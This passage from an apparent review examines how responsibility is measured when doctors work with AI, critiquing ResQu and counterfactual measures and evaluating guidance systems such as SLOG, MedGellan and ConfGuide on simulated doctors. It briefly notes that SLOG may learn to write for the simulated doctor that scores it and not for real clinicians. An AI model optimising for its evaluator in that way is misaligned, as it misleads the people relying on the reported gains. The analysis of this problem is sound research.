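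Real people are not ideal users, so Douer and Meyer compared the model's predictions with the behaviour of students at Tel Aviv University, most of them engineers. The students played quality inspectors in a factory. On each trial they saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a set of short ones, representing intact items, or a set of long ones, representing defective items. The lengths in the two sets overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. A red or green square showed how a machine had classified the item. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective item.

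In the first experiment, 60 students each completed 100 trials with a machine that was right 69 per cent of the time and 100 with one that was right 87 per cent of the time. Half the students had a hard task, because the sets overlapped a lot, and the other half had an easier one. In the second experiment, all 30 students did the hard task with two highly sensitive machines. One was tuned to the same priorities as the students. The other was tuned so strongly to avoid misses that it showed red on about 80 per cent of items, and only about half of those were defective.

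| Student's own ability | Machine | Predicted score | Measured score | Self-rated contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Less accurate | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| Weak | Accurate | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| Strong | Less accurate | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
| Strong | Accurate | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Sensitive, same priorities | 0.12 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Sensitive, over-cautious | 0.73 | 0.85 | 4.2 |

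Across the six rows, predicted and measured scores correlate at 0.98, and measured scores and self-ratings at 0.94. Douer and Meyer don't report a correlation between predictions and self-ratings, but the averages in the table give about 0.98. All three correlations use six group averages, which hide the variation among individuals. They also show only that the scores rise and fall together, not that they match. The predictions range from 0.12 to 0.87, whereas the measured scores never fall below 0.43.

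Weak students with a good machine account for most of that discrepancy. They should have left nearly everything to the machine, but they overrated their own eyesight and relied on the machine too little. In the first experiment, these students and the machine together performed worse than the machine alone, so the students would have done better to copy the coloured square. Their high scores therefore reflected a contribution that made the decisions worse. A hospital that treated a high ResQu score as proof of good oversight could reward doctors for overruling a more accurate machine.

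The self-ratings that Douer and Meyer call "subjective responsibility" also need care. They come from three questions about whether students used the machine's indications, relied on them more than on their own abilities, and could have done as well without them. A separate question, the only one to use the word "responsible", asked whether another person aided by the machine remains responsible for the classification. In the first experiment, weak students who had used the accurate machine gave this an average of 4.3 out of 7, against 2.5 for their own contribution. The two ratings are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that people may think someone can contribute little and still be responsible.

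The students' impressions of the machine's quality also explained their self-ratings better than their measured contribution did. If the same is true of doctors, a program with a good reputation could make them feel less responsible even when they rely on it little. The finding may not apply to doctors, though, because the students learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas a doctor who sends a patient home may never find out.

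### Agreement without influence

In a well-known example from the debate on autonomous weapons, which Douer and Meyer borrow from Horowitz and Scharre, an operator in a closed room presses a button to authorise fire whenever a light comes on. The operator scores 0, which seems right. But a radiologist who diagnoses every scan correctly without ever looking at the program's output would also score 0 if the program diagnosed every scan correctly, because the two would always agree.

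Douer and Meyer can reply that ResQu measures a person's *unique* contribution, and that the diagnoses would have been the same without her. This is a good answer if the hospital wants to know what it gains by having her check the program, but it doesn't show whether she made the diagnoses herself.

The problem also arises when the machine is imperfect. In the first experiment, an inspector who never made a mistake and never looked at the coloured square would score only about 0.55 beside the accurate machine. Both respond to the same defects, so the machine's output helps to predict the inspector's choices even though it doesn't influence them. This is a counterexample to Douer and Meyer's argument that the score approaches 1 as a person becomes much more sensitive than the machine. The score is only sure to do so if the machine is also close to useless.

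ResQu's underlying problem is that it measures association. It is one minus Theil's uncertainty coefficient, a standard statistic for how well one variable predicts another. A doctor and a program may agree because the doctor copies the program or because both are looking at the same lung, and the score is the same either way. ResQu can also overstate the doctor's contribution, since a doctor who ignores both the scan and the program and tosses a coin gets the maximum score of 1.

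Conversely, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) measures how much new information the AI adds to what the human already knows. The expert radiologist and the program add nothing to each other's information, so neither calculation can show whose diagnosis it is. To find out, researchers would have to change the program's output and see whether her diagnosis changed too.

### Scoring a single diagnosis

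ResQu cannot measure the human's share of a single decision, because it averages over many cases and a single case has no entropy. It therefore cannot help a family who want to know about the one scan on which their relative's fatal pneumonia was missed. It also assumes stable conditions, which no longer hold if a doctor tires towards the end of a list of forty scans or learns over a month to trust the program, or if the supplier updates the software. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the score for separate periods and checking whether it stabilises.

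For single events they later developed a different measure, which Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, base on three probability estimates. One uses only the machine's output, another only what the person observed, and the third combines both. The score shows how much closer the combined estimate lies to the person's own evidence than to the machine's. If *D* is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, the formula is:

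*Resp = D(combined, machine) / [D(combined, machine) + D(combined, human)]*

In their example, a machine classifies something as a signal, and its track record implies a 72 per cent chance that it is right. The person's observation implies only a 1 per cent chance. Combining the two gives 8 per cent, which is much closer to the person's figure, so the person's share of the decision is 79 per cent. The person rejects the signal, but it was real. The rejection is still fully reasonable under a separate calculation of expected costs and benefits, because on the evidence available it would be wrong only 8 per cent of the time.

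When the person's evidence and the machine's support the same conclusion equally strongly, this measure gives 0.5, a more sensible result for the expert who independently agrees. If both are completely certain, the formula divides zero by zero. The measure also assumes that the person combined the evidence correctly. It reflects how much a rational doctor would have taken from the scan, but the complaint against the hurried doctor is that he took almost nothing from it. An investigator would also have to reconstruct what he saw in a glance.

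Chockler and Halpern's 2004 account bases responsibility on what would have happened if people had acted differently. As Douer and Meyer summarise it, an agent's responsibility for an outcome is *1/(N+1)*, where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the agent's own action could change the outcome. In a vote of six to five, any member of the majority could have reversed the result alone, so *N* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. In a vote of eleven to nil, five others would have to switch first, so *N* is 5 and each has a responsibility of 1/6.

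A doctor with the final call always scores 1 on this account, since a different signature would have meant a different diagnosis. The careful colleague and the hurried doctor again get the same score, but the program's score can differ between them. Suppose its text mentions a shadow and the doctor correctly signs "pneumonia". If the hurried doctor would have signed "no pneumonia" without that sentence, the program also scores 1. The careful colleague would have seen the shadow anyway, so the text could have made a difference only if she had not looked, and the program scores 1/2 in her case. The scores do not have to add up to 1, so two parties can each be fully responsible.

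Douer and Meyer set this account aside because it deals with one known set of actions, whereas a designer needs an average over cases that have not happened yet. That objection does not apply to the family, but they face a different difficulty because the score depends on what the doctor would have signed after reading a different text, which a hospital's records do not contain.

### Counterfactual measures since 2025

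Recent work on counterfactual responsibility is mostly formal. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) counts an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) specifies that the strategy must work whatever the other agents do. The order of decisions can therefore matter. *Higher-Order Responsibility* considers two factories that can each poison the fish in a river. If they choose at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, so neither is responsible if the fish die. If the second factory chooses after the first, and the first has not polluted, the second can save the fish and is responsible if it does not.

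Applied to guidance, this definition comes close to proving the designers' slogan. The doctor acts last and can always prevent a wrong diagnosis by signing the right one, while the program can guarantee nothing. But the ward doctor who could not open the image also had such a "strategy", which was to sign "pneumonia" against everything she had read. The definition requires only that a successful strategy existed, not that she could have known which one it was. *Moral responsibility for AI systems* includes a formal condition about what an agent knows, alongside a causal one, and turns the result into a degree of responsibility.

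*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) comes closer to a working system, with a case study of language models that grade essays. Its framework covers deferral, in which the model flags a case for human review, and compares each wrong decision with what a human working alone would have decided. If the human would have made the same mistake alone and the model flagged the case, the human is responsible. If the model did not flag it, or the human alone would have been right, the AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism are responsible.

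These rules suit a system where the usual worry is that a case never reached a person. When the AI gives guidance, the worry is that its text misled a doctor who would have been right alone. Qi and colleagues treat errors that a human alone would have avoided as cases the AI should have flagged. They have no separate rule for a person who reviewed the case and was misled by the AI's output.

*An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (2026) is a more recent work that also uses entropy. It compares how often a human and an AI choose each available action, and uses the difference to model how likely the human is to step in. This difference measures how much their choices diverge, not how much one has influenced the other.

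### What it would take to measure text guidance

*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), on AI-assisted mathematics, warns that a percentage split between human and machine has no stable meaning until someone specifies what it measures. For guidance, the relevant quantity is how much the text changes the diagnosis. The ResQu formula cannot simply be applied to a guidance system's records, because almost every description of a scan is unique, whereas a coloured square has only two values. If each text appears only once in the data, beside one diagnosis, the text always identifies the diagnosis. The calculated *H(X|Y)* is then 0, so every doctor scores 0, however carefully they looked at the scan.

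One remedy is to replace each text with the diagnosis that other doctors infer from it without seeing the scan. Another is to train a model to predict diagnoses from texts, test it on new cases, and use its average error in bits to estimate the remaining uncertainty. A poor predictor would make the doctors look more independent than they are. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. It audits a related score, which uses a language model's probabilities to estimate the human contribution to AI-assisted writing, and finds that the score gives too much credit for rare strings of text that anyone could copy.

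Neither remedy separates copying from independent agreement. To do that, researchers need to keep the scan the same and vary the text. Several doctors would first diagnose each scan without help. The researchers would then randomly give some of them a text that mentions the shadow and others one that omits it. If careful doctors diagnose pneumonia with either version, the text has had no measurable influence on them. Suppose that hurried doctors diagnose it 90 per cent of the time when the text mentions the shadow and 10 per cent when it does not. With equal numbers reading each version, knowing which text a doctor received reduces the uncertainty about the diagnosis from 1 bit to 0.47, so the text accounts for about half of what these doctors decide on that scan.

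Such an experiment would need scans with confirmed diagnoses, a fixed version of the program, doctors working at their normal pace, and many readings. If a doctor and a program with evenly split diagnoses agree on 95 of 100 scans, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to 98 per cent, which corresponds to ResQu scores from about 0.5 down to 0.15. Even a large study might miss some of the program's influence. Ye points to findings that AI tends to shape small decisions along the way, and that users do not always notice this. No published study appears to have calculated either ResQu or Chockler and Halpern's measure for doctors reading text guidance.

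## Tests of guidance systems on simulated doctors

A simulated doctor is a model that stands in for the physician in a test. Researchers can run it on the same scan with and without a written description, and no memory carries over between runs. A real doctor who has read the description cannot then judge the scan afresh. Simulated doctors are therefore an easy way to study the influence of guidance, provided that they respond to it roughly as real doctors do.

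Banerjee and colleagues have used them to test three LtG systems, called SLOG, MedGellan and ConfGuide. Most of the results take the form of precision, recall and F1. Suppose a set of scans contains 100 real findings, and a doctor reports 80 findings, of which 40 are real. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real, here 50 per cent. Recall is the share of real findings that the doctor reports, here 40 per cent. F1 combines the two:

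*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

In this example it comes to 44 per cent. Micro-F1 pools the findings for all conditions, so common conditions dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each condition, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one.

### SLOG

SLOG, short for "Surrogate-based Learning to Guide", trains a program to write descriptions that help with a particular decision. It starts from a model that can already write captions for X-rays, and it repeats four steps:

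1. The model writes captions for a small set of scans.
2. A doctor scores each caption for how much it helps in reaching a diagnosis.
3. Engineers fit a second model, the surrogate, to these scores, so that it can score further captions without the doctor.
4. They fine-tune the caption model to earn high scores from the surrogate while still writing plausible radiology text.

The last step minimises a combined loss:

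*loss = caption loss − λ × average surrogate score*

The caption loss measures how badly the model reproduces real reports, and λ sets the weight given to the scores. Without the caption loss, the model could learn to produce nonsense that the surrogate rates highly. The surrogate uses the internal representation of the captions as its input, and fine-tuning changes that representation, so the engineers fit a new surrogate in each round.

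In the 2023 paper containing the "by construction" claim, Banerjee and colleagues tested only the third step. No doctor scored anything for the paper. Instead, the researchers computed the "human judgments" from existing radiology reports. For each condition on a standard list, they gave a report 1 if it described the condition as present, −1 if absent, and 0 if unclear or not mentioned, then used the sum as the judgment. This sum is a poor measure of usefulness, because a report that rules out ten diseases scores lower than one that mentions none, although the first gives the doctor far more information.

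The surrogate's typical error on 1,627 test examples, measured on scores and not diagnoses, was 0.1828. The researchers describe this as well within the variance of the judgments, which they give as 0.1817. If 0.1817 is actually the standard deviation, the surrogate did no better than guessing the average score every time. If it is the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, the surrogate accounted for about 82 per cent of the variation in the scores.

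The 2026 revision of the 2024 follow-up does test diagnoses. Its simulated doctor is HumanProxy, a classifier that takes a scan and a caption and marks each of 14 labels as present, absent or unclear. HumanProxy was trained on radiologists' findings, paired with labels that an automatic tool had extracted from the same radiologists' impressions. The scores that train the surrogate now record whether HumanProxy got each label right. Banerjee and colleagues applied SLOG to three caption models and compared the results with those of the original models and of versions that had extra training on reports but no surrogate score.

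| Caption model | Original, micro-F1 | Extra training only, micro-F1 | SLOG, micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | 32.2 | 32.6 | 33.9 |
| R2GenCMN | 29.5 | 31.3 | 32.0 |
| R2GenMamba | 29.7 | 31.0 | 32.9 |

SLOG beats extra training alone by between 0.7 and 1.9 points. The gain is consistent, but all the scores are low. In the main evaluation, the simulated doctor missed at least 97 per cent of pneumonias whichever text it read, and recall was 8 per cent at best when measured with an alternative labelling tool. The tests also compare only one text with another, and there is no result for HumanProxy reading a scan alone. The results suggest that SLOG's descriptions are better than its rivals', but they don't show whether a doctor does better with those descriptions than without any.

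SLOG may be learning to write for HumanProxy, the simulated doctor that tests it, rather than for real doctors. The surrogate used to train SLOG has the same architecture as HumanProxy and learns from the same tenth of the training data. The researchers foresaw a cruder version of this problem, in which SLOG scores well with the surrogate by producing text unrelated to the scan. They found that SLOG's captions resembled real reports about as closely as its rivals' captions did. This suggests that the captions aren't gibberish, but a caption can resemble a real report and still suit HumanProxy better than it would suit a radiologist.

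A second experiment in the same paper avoids the problem by using pictures of coloured shapes and six yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a large red sphere or a green object. A simple program answers each question by searching the caption for the objects. Micro-F1 was 97.1 with SLOG, compared with 95.1 with extra training alone, which is good evidence that SLOG makes captions mention what a question requires. But the program acting as the decision maker treats the caption as true and does not use the picture, so the caption alone determines its answers.

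### MedGellan

MedGellan is a guidance system that needs no training. One language model reads a patient's records and writes guidance, and a second plays the physician and makes the diagnosis. Banerjee and colleagues tested it in 2025 on 1,366 hospital admissions. For each patient, the first model received the triage note, which records symptoms and vital signs on arrival at the emergency department, and the radiologist's written report on a chest X-ray.

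Under its prompt, the assistant must reason in the order a hospital gathers evidence. It forms a first suspicion from the triage note, revises it using the radiology report, and writes a summary. It must not give a final diagnosis, because its role is "to guide, not classify". But it must also highlight the most probable concerns with confidence levels, such as "high likelihood of X". A text that reads "high likelihood of pneumonia" would satisfy both instructions, but a reader in a hurry would find it hard to tell from a recommendation.

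The simulated physician receives only this text. Like the ward doctor who could not open the image, it has to work without the image, but it has no triage note either. It can contribute general medical knowledge, but its only information about the patient is what the assistant selected.

Its task was to predict the codes that the hospital assigned at discharge under ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. The test scored both broad chapters, such as diseases of the respiratory system, and the narrower categories within them. The table compares physicians who read the triage note and the radiology report with physicians who read only the guidance. The figures are for chapters, with all the codes pooled.

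| Simulated physician | Precision, records → guidance | Recall, records → guidance | F1, records → guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.15 → 0.38 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 → 0.65 | 0.27 → 0.40 | 0.39 → 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.78 → 0.72 | 0.19 → 0.30 | 0.31 → 0.42 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.60 → 0.59 | 0.26 → 0.30 | 0.36 → 0.40 |

Guidance raised recall and F1 for all four simulated doctors and lowered precision for three. The researchers consider this a good trade-off, since a missed disease is usually worse than a false alarm. The gains were smaller at the level of categories. The best F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.22, and the doctor with that score still found only 17 per cent of the correct categories.

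I would expect a human physician to do at least as well with two documents as with one. These simulated physicians did not.

Three of the four simulated doctors did worse when they received the radiology report as well as the triage note, and the fourth did no better. Guidance may therefore help partly by compensating for a weakness of language models, which seem to struggle with raw notes. Llama 3 70B also served as the assistant, so in one row of the table the same model wrote the guidance and then read it. Its improvement may show only that a language model does better when it works in two stages. No physician in the test reads the records and the guidance together, though that arrangement would best allow a doctor to check the guidance.

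### ConfGuide and conformal risk control

ConfGuide, a program from 2026, uses a filter to screen each X-ray for 14 labels. MedGemma 27B, a vision-language model from Google, then writes arguments for and against each label the filter flags. The doctor sees both the scan and the arguments.

The filter uses CheXzero, a classifier trained on 377,110 pairs of scans and reports (Tiu, Talius and colleagues, 2022, *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning*). CheXzero compares how well a scan matches a phrase such as "consolidation" with how well it matches "no consolidation", and turns the difference into a score between 0 and 1. Someone then has to choose the threshold score at which the filter flags a label. The filter misses many diseases if the threshold is high and flags nearly everything if it is low.

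Conformal risk control, a method from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), sets the threshold so that the average rate of misses stays within a chosen limit, α. It needs a calibration set of *n* scans with known labels. Let *Lᵢ(λ)* be the share of the true labels on scan *i* that the filter misses when it flags every label scoring at least 1 − λ. A larger λ means a lower threshold, more flags and fewer misses. The method picks the smallest λ for which:

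*(L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α*

The extra 1 stands for the next patient, whose true labels nobody knows yet. The formula assumes the filter will miss all of them and still requires the average to stay within the limit. ConfGuide has 202 calibration scans and an α of 0.45, so the observed misses must average no more than 0.447. With that many scans, the assumption barely tightens the limit.

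Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected miss rate for a new patient is then at most α, under two main conditions. First, the miss rate must never rise as λ grows, which holds here because a lower threshold can only add flags. Second, the new patient must be exchangeable with the calibration patients, meaning roughly that they could all have come from the same pool in any order. The second condition may not hold at a clinic with a different scanner or sicker patients.

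The guarantee is also an average over patients, so the filter can miss every finding in one patient if it does well enough on the others. The guarantee covers only the filter's misses, not the doctor's. Flagging more labels also produces more arguments against them, any of which might persuade a doctor to reject a correct flag, so the combined misses of the filter and the doctor could rise or fall. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to losses that can move in either direction, but ConfGuide uses the original version.

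A limit of 0.45 is very loose for a medical test. Angelopoulos and colleagues set α at 0.1 in their demonstration on images of gut polyps. Banerjee and colleagues considered 0.1 for ConfGuide, but at that setting the filter flagged an average of 11.6 of the 14 labels, so it filtered out very little. At 0.45 it flagged 7.3. They chose 0.45 because the miss rate stayed flat over the longest range of settings there, so small changes in the calibration data would matter less. This is a reasonable engineering criterion, but it doesn't take into account how many missed diseases a hospital or a patient would accept. They also chose α after looking at the calibration results, although the theorem requires it to be fixed in advance. On the test scans the miss rate was 0.431, still within the limit.

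### Findings that the doctor never reviews

The paper's recall figures imply that the filter marked 35 per cent of the correct labels in the 500 test scans as absent (487 of 1,392), and the doctor could not restore them. This is lower than the 43 per cent average because it pools all the labels instead of averaging the rates for each scan.

| Label | Correct labels | Removed by the filter |
|---|---|---|
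| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (heart and central chest) | 253 | 115 |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 153 | 26 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 151 | 38 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 78 | 15 |
| Lung opacity | 264 | 12 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 104 | 8 |
| Pneumonia | 11 | 2 |
| Five rarer findings | 55 | 6 |
| Support devices | 261 | 228 |
| No finding | 62 | 37 |

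The total overstates the medical problem because it includes "support devices", which are objects such as tubes and pacemakers, and "no finding", which means a clear scan. Without these two labels, the filter removed 222 of 1,069 correct labels, or 21 per cent. More than half of those 222 were for enlarged cardiomediastinum. An ordinary threshold of 0.5 would have removed more correct labels overall than conformal risk control did.

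Still, the filter dropped pneumonia for two of the 11 patients who had it, and no doctor decided that those two were free of it. Even a doctor who judged every flagged label perfectly would have found only 65 per cent of the correct labels.

A hospital could easily remove the restriction by letting doctors add their own findings. That would restore their authority to make the diagnosis, but it might not recover all the missing findings. The prescribers were also free to look for errors themselves, and they still missed more when their software gave no warning.

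### How the arguments change the doctor's answers

Banerjee and colleagues simulated the doctor with two models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL-8B. They report that micro-F1 rose from 36.05 for the filter alone to 50.76 for ConfGuide with the GPT-4o-mini doctor. The guidance accounted for less than half of this gain.

| Simulated doctor | Filter alone, micro-F1 | Doctor without guidance, micro-F1 | Doctor with guidance, micro-F1 |
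|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.05 | 47.07 | 50.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36.05 | 42.34 | 48.94 |

Letting GPT-4o-mini look at the scans and reject flags added 11.02 points, and the arguments added another 3.69. For Qwen, the arguments added 6.60. Macro-F1, which weights rare and common diseases equally, rose by less than a point for both models when the doctor received guidance.

The overall improvement combines large gains and large losses. For oedema, the GPT-4o-mini doctor had a recall of 80.77 per cent without guidance and 39.74 per cent with it. When it saw only the scan, it kept all 63 patients with oedema whom the filter had flagged, but it rejected 32 of them after reading the arguments. The arguments made the doctor diagnose oedema half as often without making it any better at telling who had it, as precision was 49.22 per cent without guidance and 48.44 per cent with it. Qwen's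 recall for oedema also fell, from 80.77 to 56.41 per cent.

The program issued no verdicts of its own, yet the simulated doctor reversed half of its correct verdicts. The scans and flags were the same in both conditions, so the program's arguments are the obvious explanation. The paper gives no error margins, and a language model may answer differently when asked twice, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a change.

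The prompt suggests how this might happen. It tells MedGemma to interpret honestly rather than defend the flag, and that one side may be weaker than the other. But it also requires MedGemma to name the most likely alternative explanation for every flagged finding, including the correct ones. If MedGemma finds nothing in favour of a finding, it must output a fixed sentence to that effect, which most readers would take to mean "absent". In the paper's own example, the list of arguments against atelectasis begins with a diagnosis, that the shadow is more suggestive of consolidation or fluid.

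For an enlarged heart, the arguments had the opposite effect. The filter flagged 148 scans, 113 of them correctly. Without guidance, the GPT-4o-mini doctor rejected 27 flags, 19 of them mistakenly. With guidance, it accepted all 148, and its accuracy improved because it stopped disagreeing with the filter. A hospital that cares only about accuracy should welcome this, but one reason for presenting arguments on both sides was to reduce anchoring, and for this condition the doctor with guidance added nothing to the filter's output.

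ConfGuide helped the GPT-4o-mini doctor with pneumonia, where it kept all nine correct flags with guidance and seven without. For pneumothorax, in which air escapes around the lung and can collapse it, the filter flagged eight of the nine cases, and both simulated doctors rejected all eight after reading the arguments. Without guidance, GPT-4o-mini had also rejected all eight, but Qwen had kept two. If a real doctor did the same, the record would show that she overruled a correct warning, and it would be easy to overlook the arguments that may have persuaded her.

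### How closely simulated doctors resemble real ones

In the study by Tiu and colleagues, three radiologists read the same 500 test scans and had a mean F1 of 61.9 per cent on five common findings. The GPT-4o-mini doctor averages 54.2 on those findings without guidance and 55.0 with it. CheXzero, the classifier ConfGuide uses, reached 60.6 alone with a threshold tuned separately for each finding, which is better than the whole ConfGuide system did. The guidance helped a reader weaker than a radiologist, but it may not help a stronger one. On oedema it could do harm, since the simulated doctor scored 61.2 without the arguments, above the radiologists' 58.3, and only 43.7 with them.

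Simulated doctors may also give a text more or less weight than people would. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested how language models respond to a clinician's opinion. The researchers gave a model each case 20 times alone, 20 times with an expert's assessment and 20 times with a poor one, then measured how much of the assessment reappeared in its answers. The same procedure would suit the simulated doctors in LtG tests. If they repeated planted errors as readily as sound observations, their high scores with good guidance would be weak evidence of good judgment.

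Real doctors respond to circumstances that the simulations leave out. *SimClinician* (2025), which describes a simulated setting for studying psychologists who work with AI, cites earlier research showing that physicians under heavy mental load are more likely to reject an algorithm's advice, to preserve their autonomy, and that they override advice at different rates depending on whether it sounds assertive or cautious. The doctor with forty scans might therefore resist the program instead of following it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians resisted wrong advice much less often when it came with a supporting citation. The nine physicians in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) often adopted only some of an AI's suggestions. None of the LtG tests checks whether a simulated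 doctor resists wrong advice less when it includes a citation, or adopts only some of the suggestions.

Simulated people can be checked against humans. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) used a language model to play patients describing their symptoms. To choose the model, the study had three physicians play the same role and picked the model whose conversations were closest to theirs. Part of the study was then repeated with a different model as the patient, and the results largely held. Banerjee and colleagues vary the model that plays the doctor in MedGellan and ConfGuide, which guards against results that depend on one model. But they report no comparison of how simulated and real doctors respond to the same guidance, so a weakness shared by all the models would go unnoticed.

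### Two small tests with clinicians

Two of these papers involved real clinicians. For the revised SLOG paper, a pulmonologist with three years of experience assessed 55 texts by SLOG and 55 by its closest rival about the same scans, without knowing which system had written each one. Micro-F1 was 31.83 with SLOG's texts and 29.51 with the rival's. With SLOG's texts, the pulmonologist identified 46 of 100 correct labels and reported 143 false ones, compared with 36 correct and 108 false with the rival's. The researchers argue that over-detection is often less risky than missing a disease. Of nine pneumonias, the pulmonologist found one with SLOG's texts and none with the rival's. The pulmonologist was not also tested without guidance, so the test cannot show whether either system helped.

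In the ConfGuide study, two clinicians made 15 decisions each. Banerjee and colleagues report no scores, but say that ConfGuide helped the clinicians identify some conditions correctly and failed to help with a minority of them. Even with scores, 30 decisions would be too few to estimate accuracy precisely. If the clinicians had been right 24 times, their true accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from 61 to 92 per cent.

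The researchers say that reliable conclusions require a large study with human participants, which they call a critical next step. For that study to help answer questions about responsibility as well as accuracy, participants would also have to be free to report findings that the filter had removed.

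## Experiments on whether advice without a recommendation leaves judgment independent

Researchers have used simpler systems to test the idea behind LtG, that a description leaves people's judgment freer than a recommendation does. The most useful of these experiments include some wrong output, because when people agree with correct output, it is unclear whether they copied it or reached the same conclusion independently.

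### A flag instead of a recommendation

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians from the United States and Canada and 516 lay people to each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental-health emergency, and participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied the man's race and religion, so the same emergency could involve a white man for one participant and an African-American man for another.

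One group decided without AI, and the other four saw a language model's output. For two of those four, the researchers had trained the model to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, while the other two saw output from an even-handed model. One group in each pair received a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") and the other received a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

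The table shows odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio of 1 means race or religion made no difference. If participants called the police for 30 per cent of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40 per cent of African-American men in the same situation.

| Participants | Man in crisis | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | African-American, compared with white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
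| Clinicians | Muslim, compared with no religion mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Lay people | African-American, compared with white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Lay people | Muslim, compared with no religion mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the ratios for the biased recommendation differ from 1 by more than chance would explain. That alone does not prove the flag was safer, because the difference between the two designs could be due to chance. The published confidence intervals imply a clear difference between the designs for religion but not for race.

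A second analysis gives stronger evidence. Adam and colleagues measured how much the model's advice changed the odds that participants called the police. When the biased model recommended calling the police, the odds were multiplied by 2.82 among clinicians and 3.82 among lay people. When it only flagged a risk of violence, they were multiplied by 0.87 and 0.99, so the flag had no detectable influence on either group.

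This is the best evidence so far in favour of guidance, because the flag carried the same information as the recommendation. Participants knew that a risk of violence was the only reason to call the police, so any of them could have inferred the recommendation from the flag. Leaving that small step to them seems to have been enough to keep their decisions independent.

However, participants who ignored the biased model's flags may have been ignoring all flags. Lay people showed no clear response to the even-handed model's flags either, though clinicians did, with a ratio of 1.57. The study measured how often participants called the police, but not whether they were right to, so it cannot show whether ignoring the flags improved their decisions. The flag groups also saw less output, because they saw nothing when the model favoured medical help, while the recommendation groups saw a recommendation.

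A one-line flag is also easier to dismiss than a page of argument. ConfGuide never recommended a diagnosis to its simulated doctor, but its arguments still led the doctor to abandon correct diagnoses. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that the fluent, assured language of generative models makes automation bias more likely, though the studies it reviews did not test this.

### Making people think before they see the answer

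An older approach keeps the recommendation but puts an obstacle in front of it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such obstacles, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. Participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended a substitution but misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

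Some participants saw the recommendation and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it. The analysis covers 199 people recruited online, each of whom worked under two of the conditions. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient.

| Condition | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
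|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Immediate recommendation | 56% | 8% |
| Recommendation with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Designs that made people stop and think more than tripled the success rate on the meals the AI got wrong, an effect of about 0.66 standard deviations. But people without any AI still did nearly twice as well on those meals. Evidently, even with these designs, many participants who could have found the right ingredient alone failed to find it after seeing the wrong one.

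The equal totals imply that participants in the forcing conditions did slightly worse on the meals the AI got right, at roughly 67 per cent compared with 72. With this AI, the harm from their extra independence on those meals cancelled out the benefit on the others.

Users rated the forcing designs more complex than the immediate recommendation (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, though chance could explain these differences. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose its software by staff preference might therefore choose the version with which staff catch the fewest errors.

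People who enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, benefited more from forcing when they had to find both the ingredient and its best substitute, which was the full task. They were also the ones who clearly liked forcing less.

### Explaining without recommending

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, removed the recommendation. Participants saw two meals and decided which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. In the explanation-only design, they received a fact from a simulated AI, like "Avocados are a significant source of fat", and had to work out the answer themselves.

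To test whether people had thought about the explanation, the researchers later asked them a question about the same fact without help. They scored learning as the share of the possible improvement each participant achieved, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect score. Each of the three main experiments included comparison questions on which participants learned only whether they had answered correctly.

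| Design | Participants | Learning with AI | Learning with simple feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
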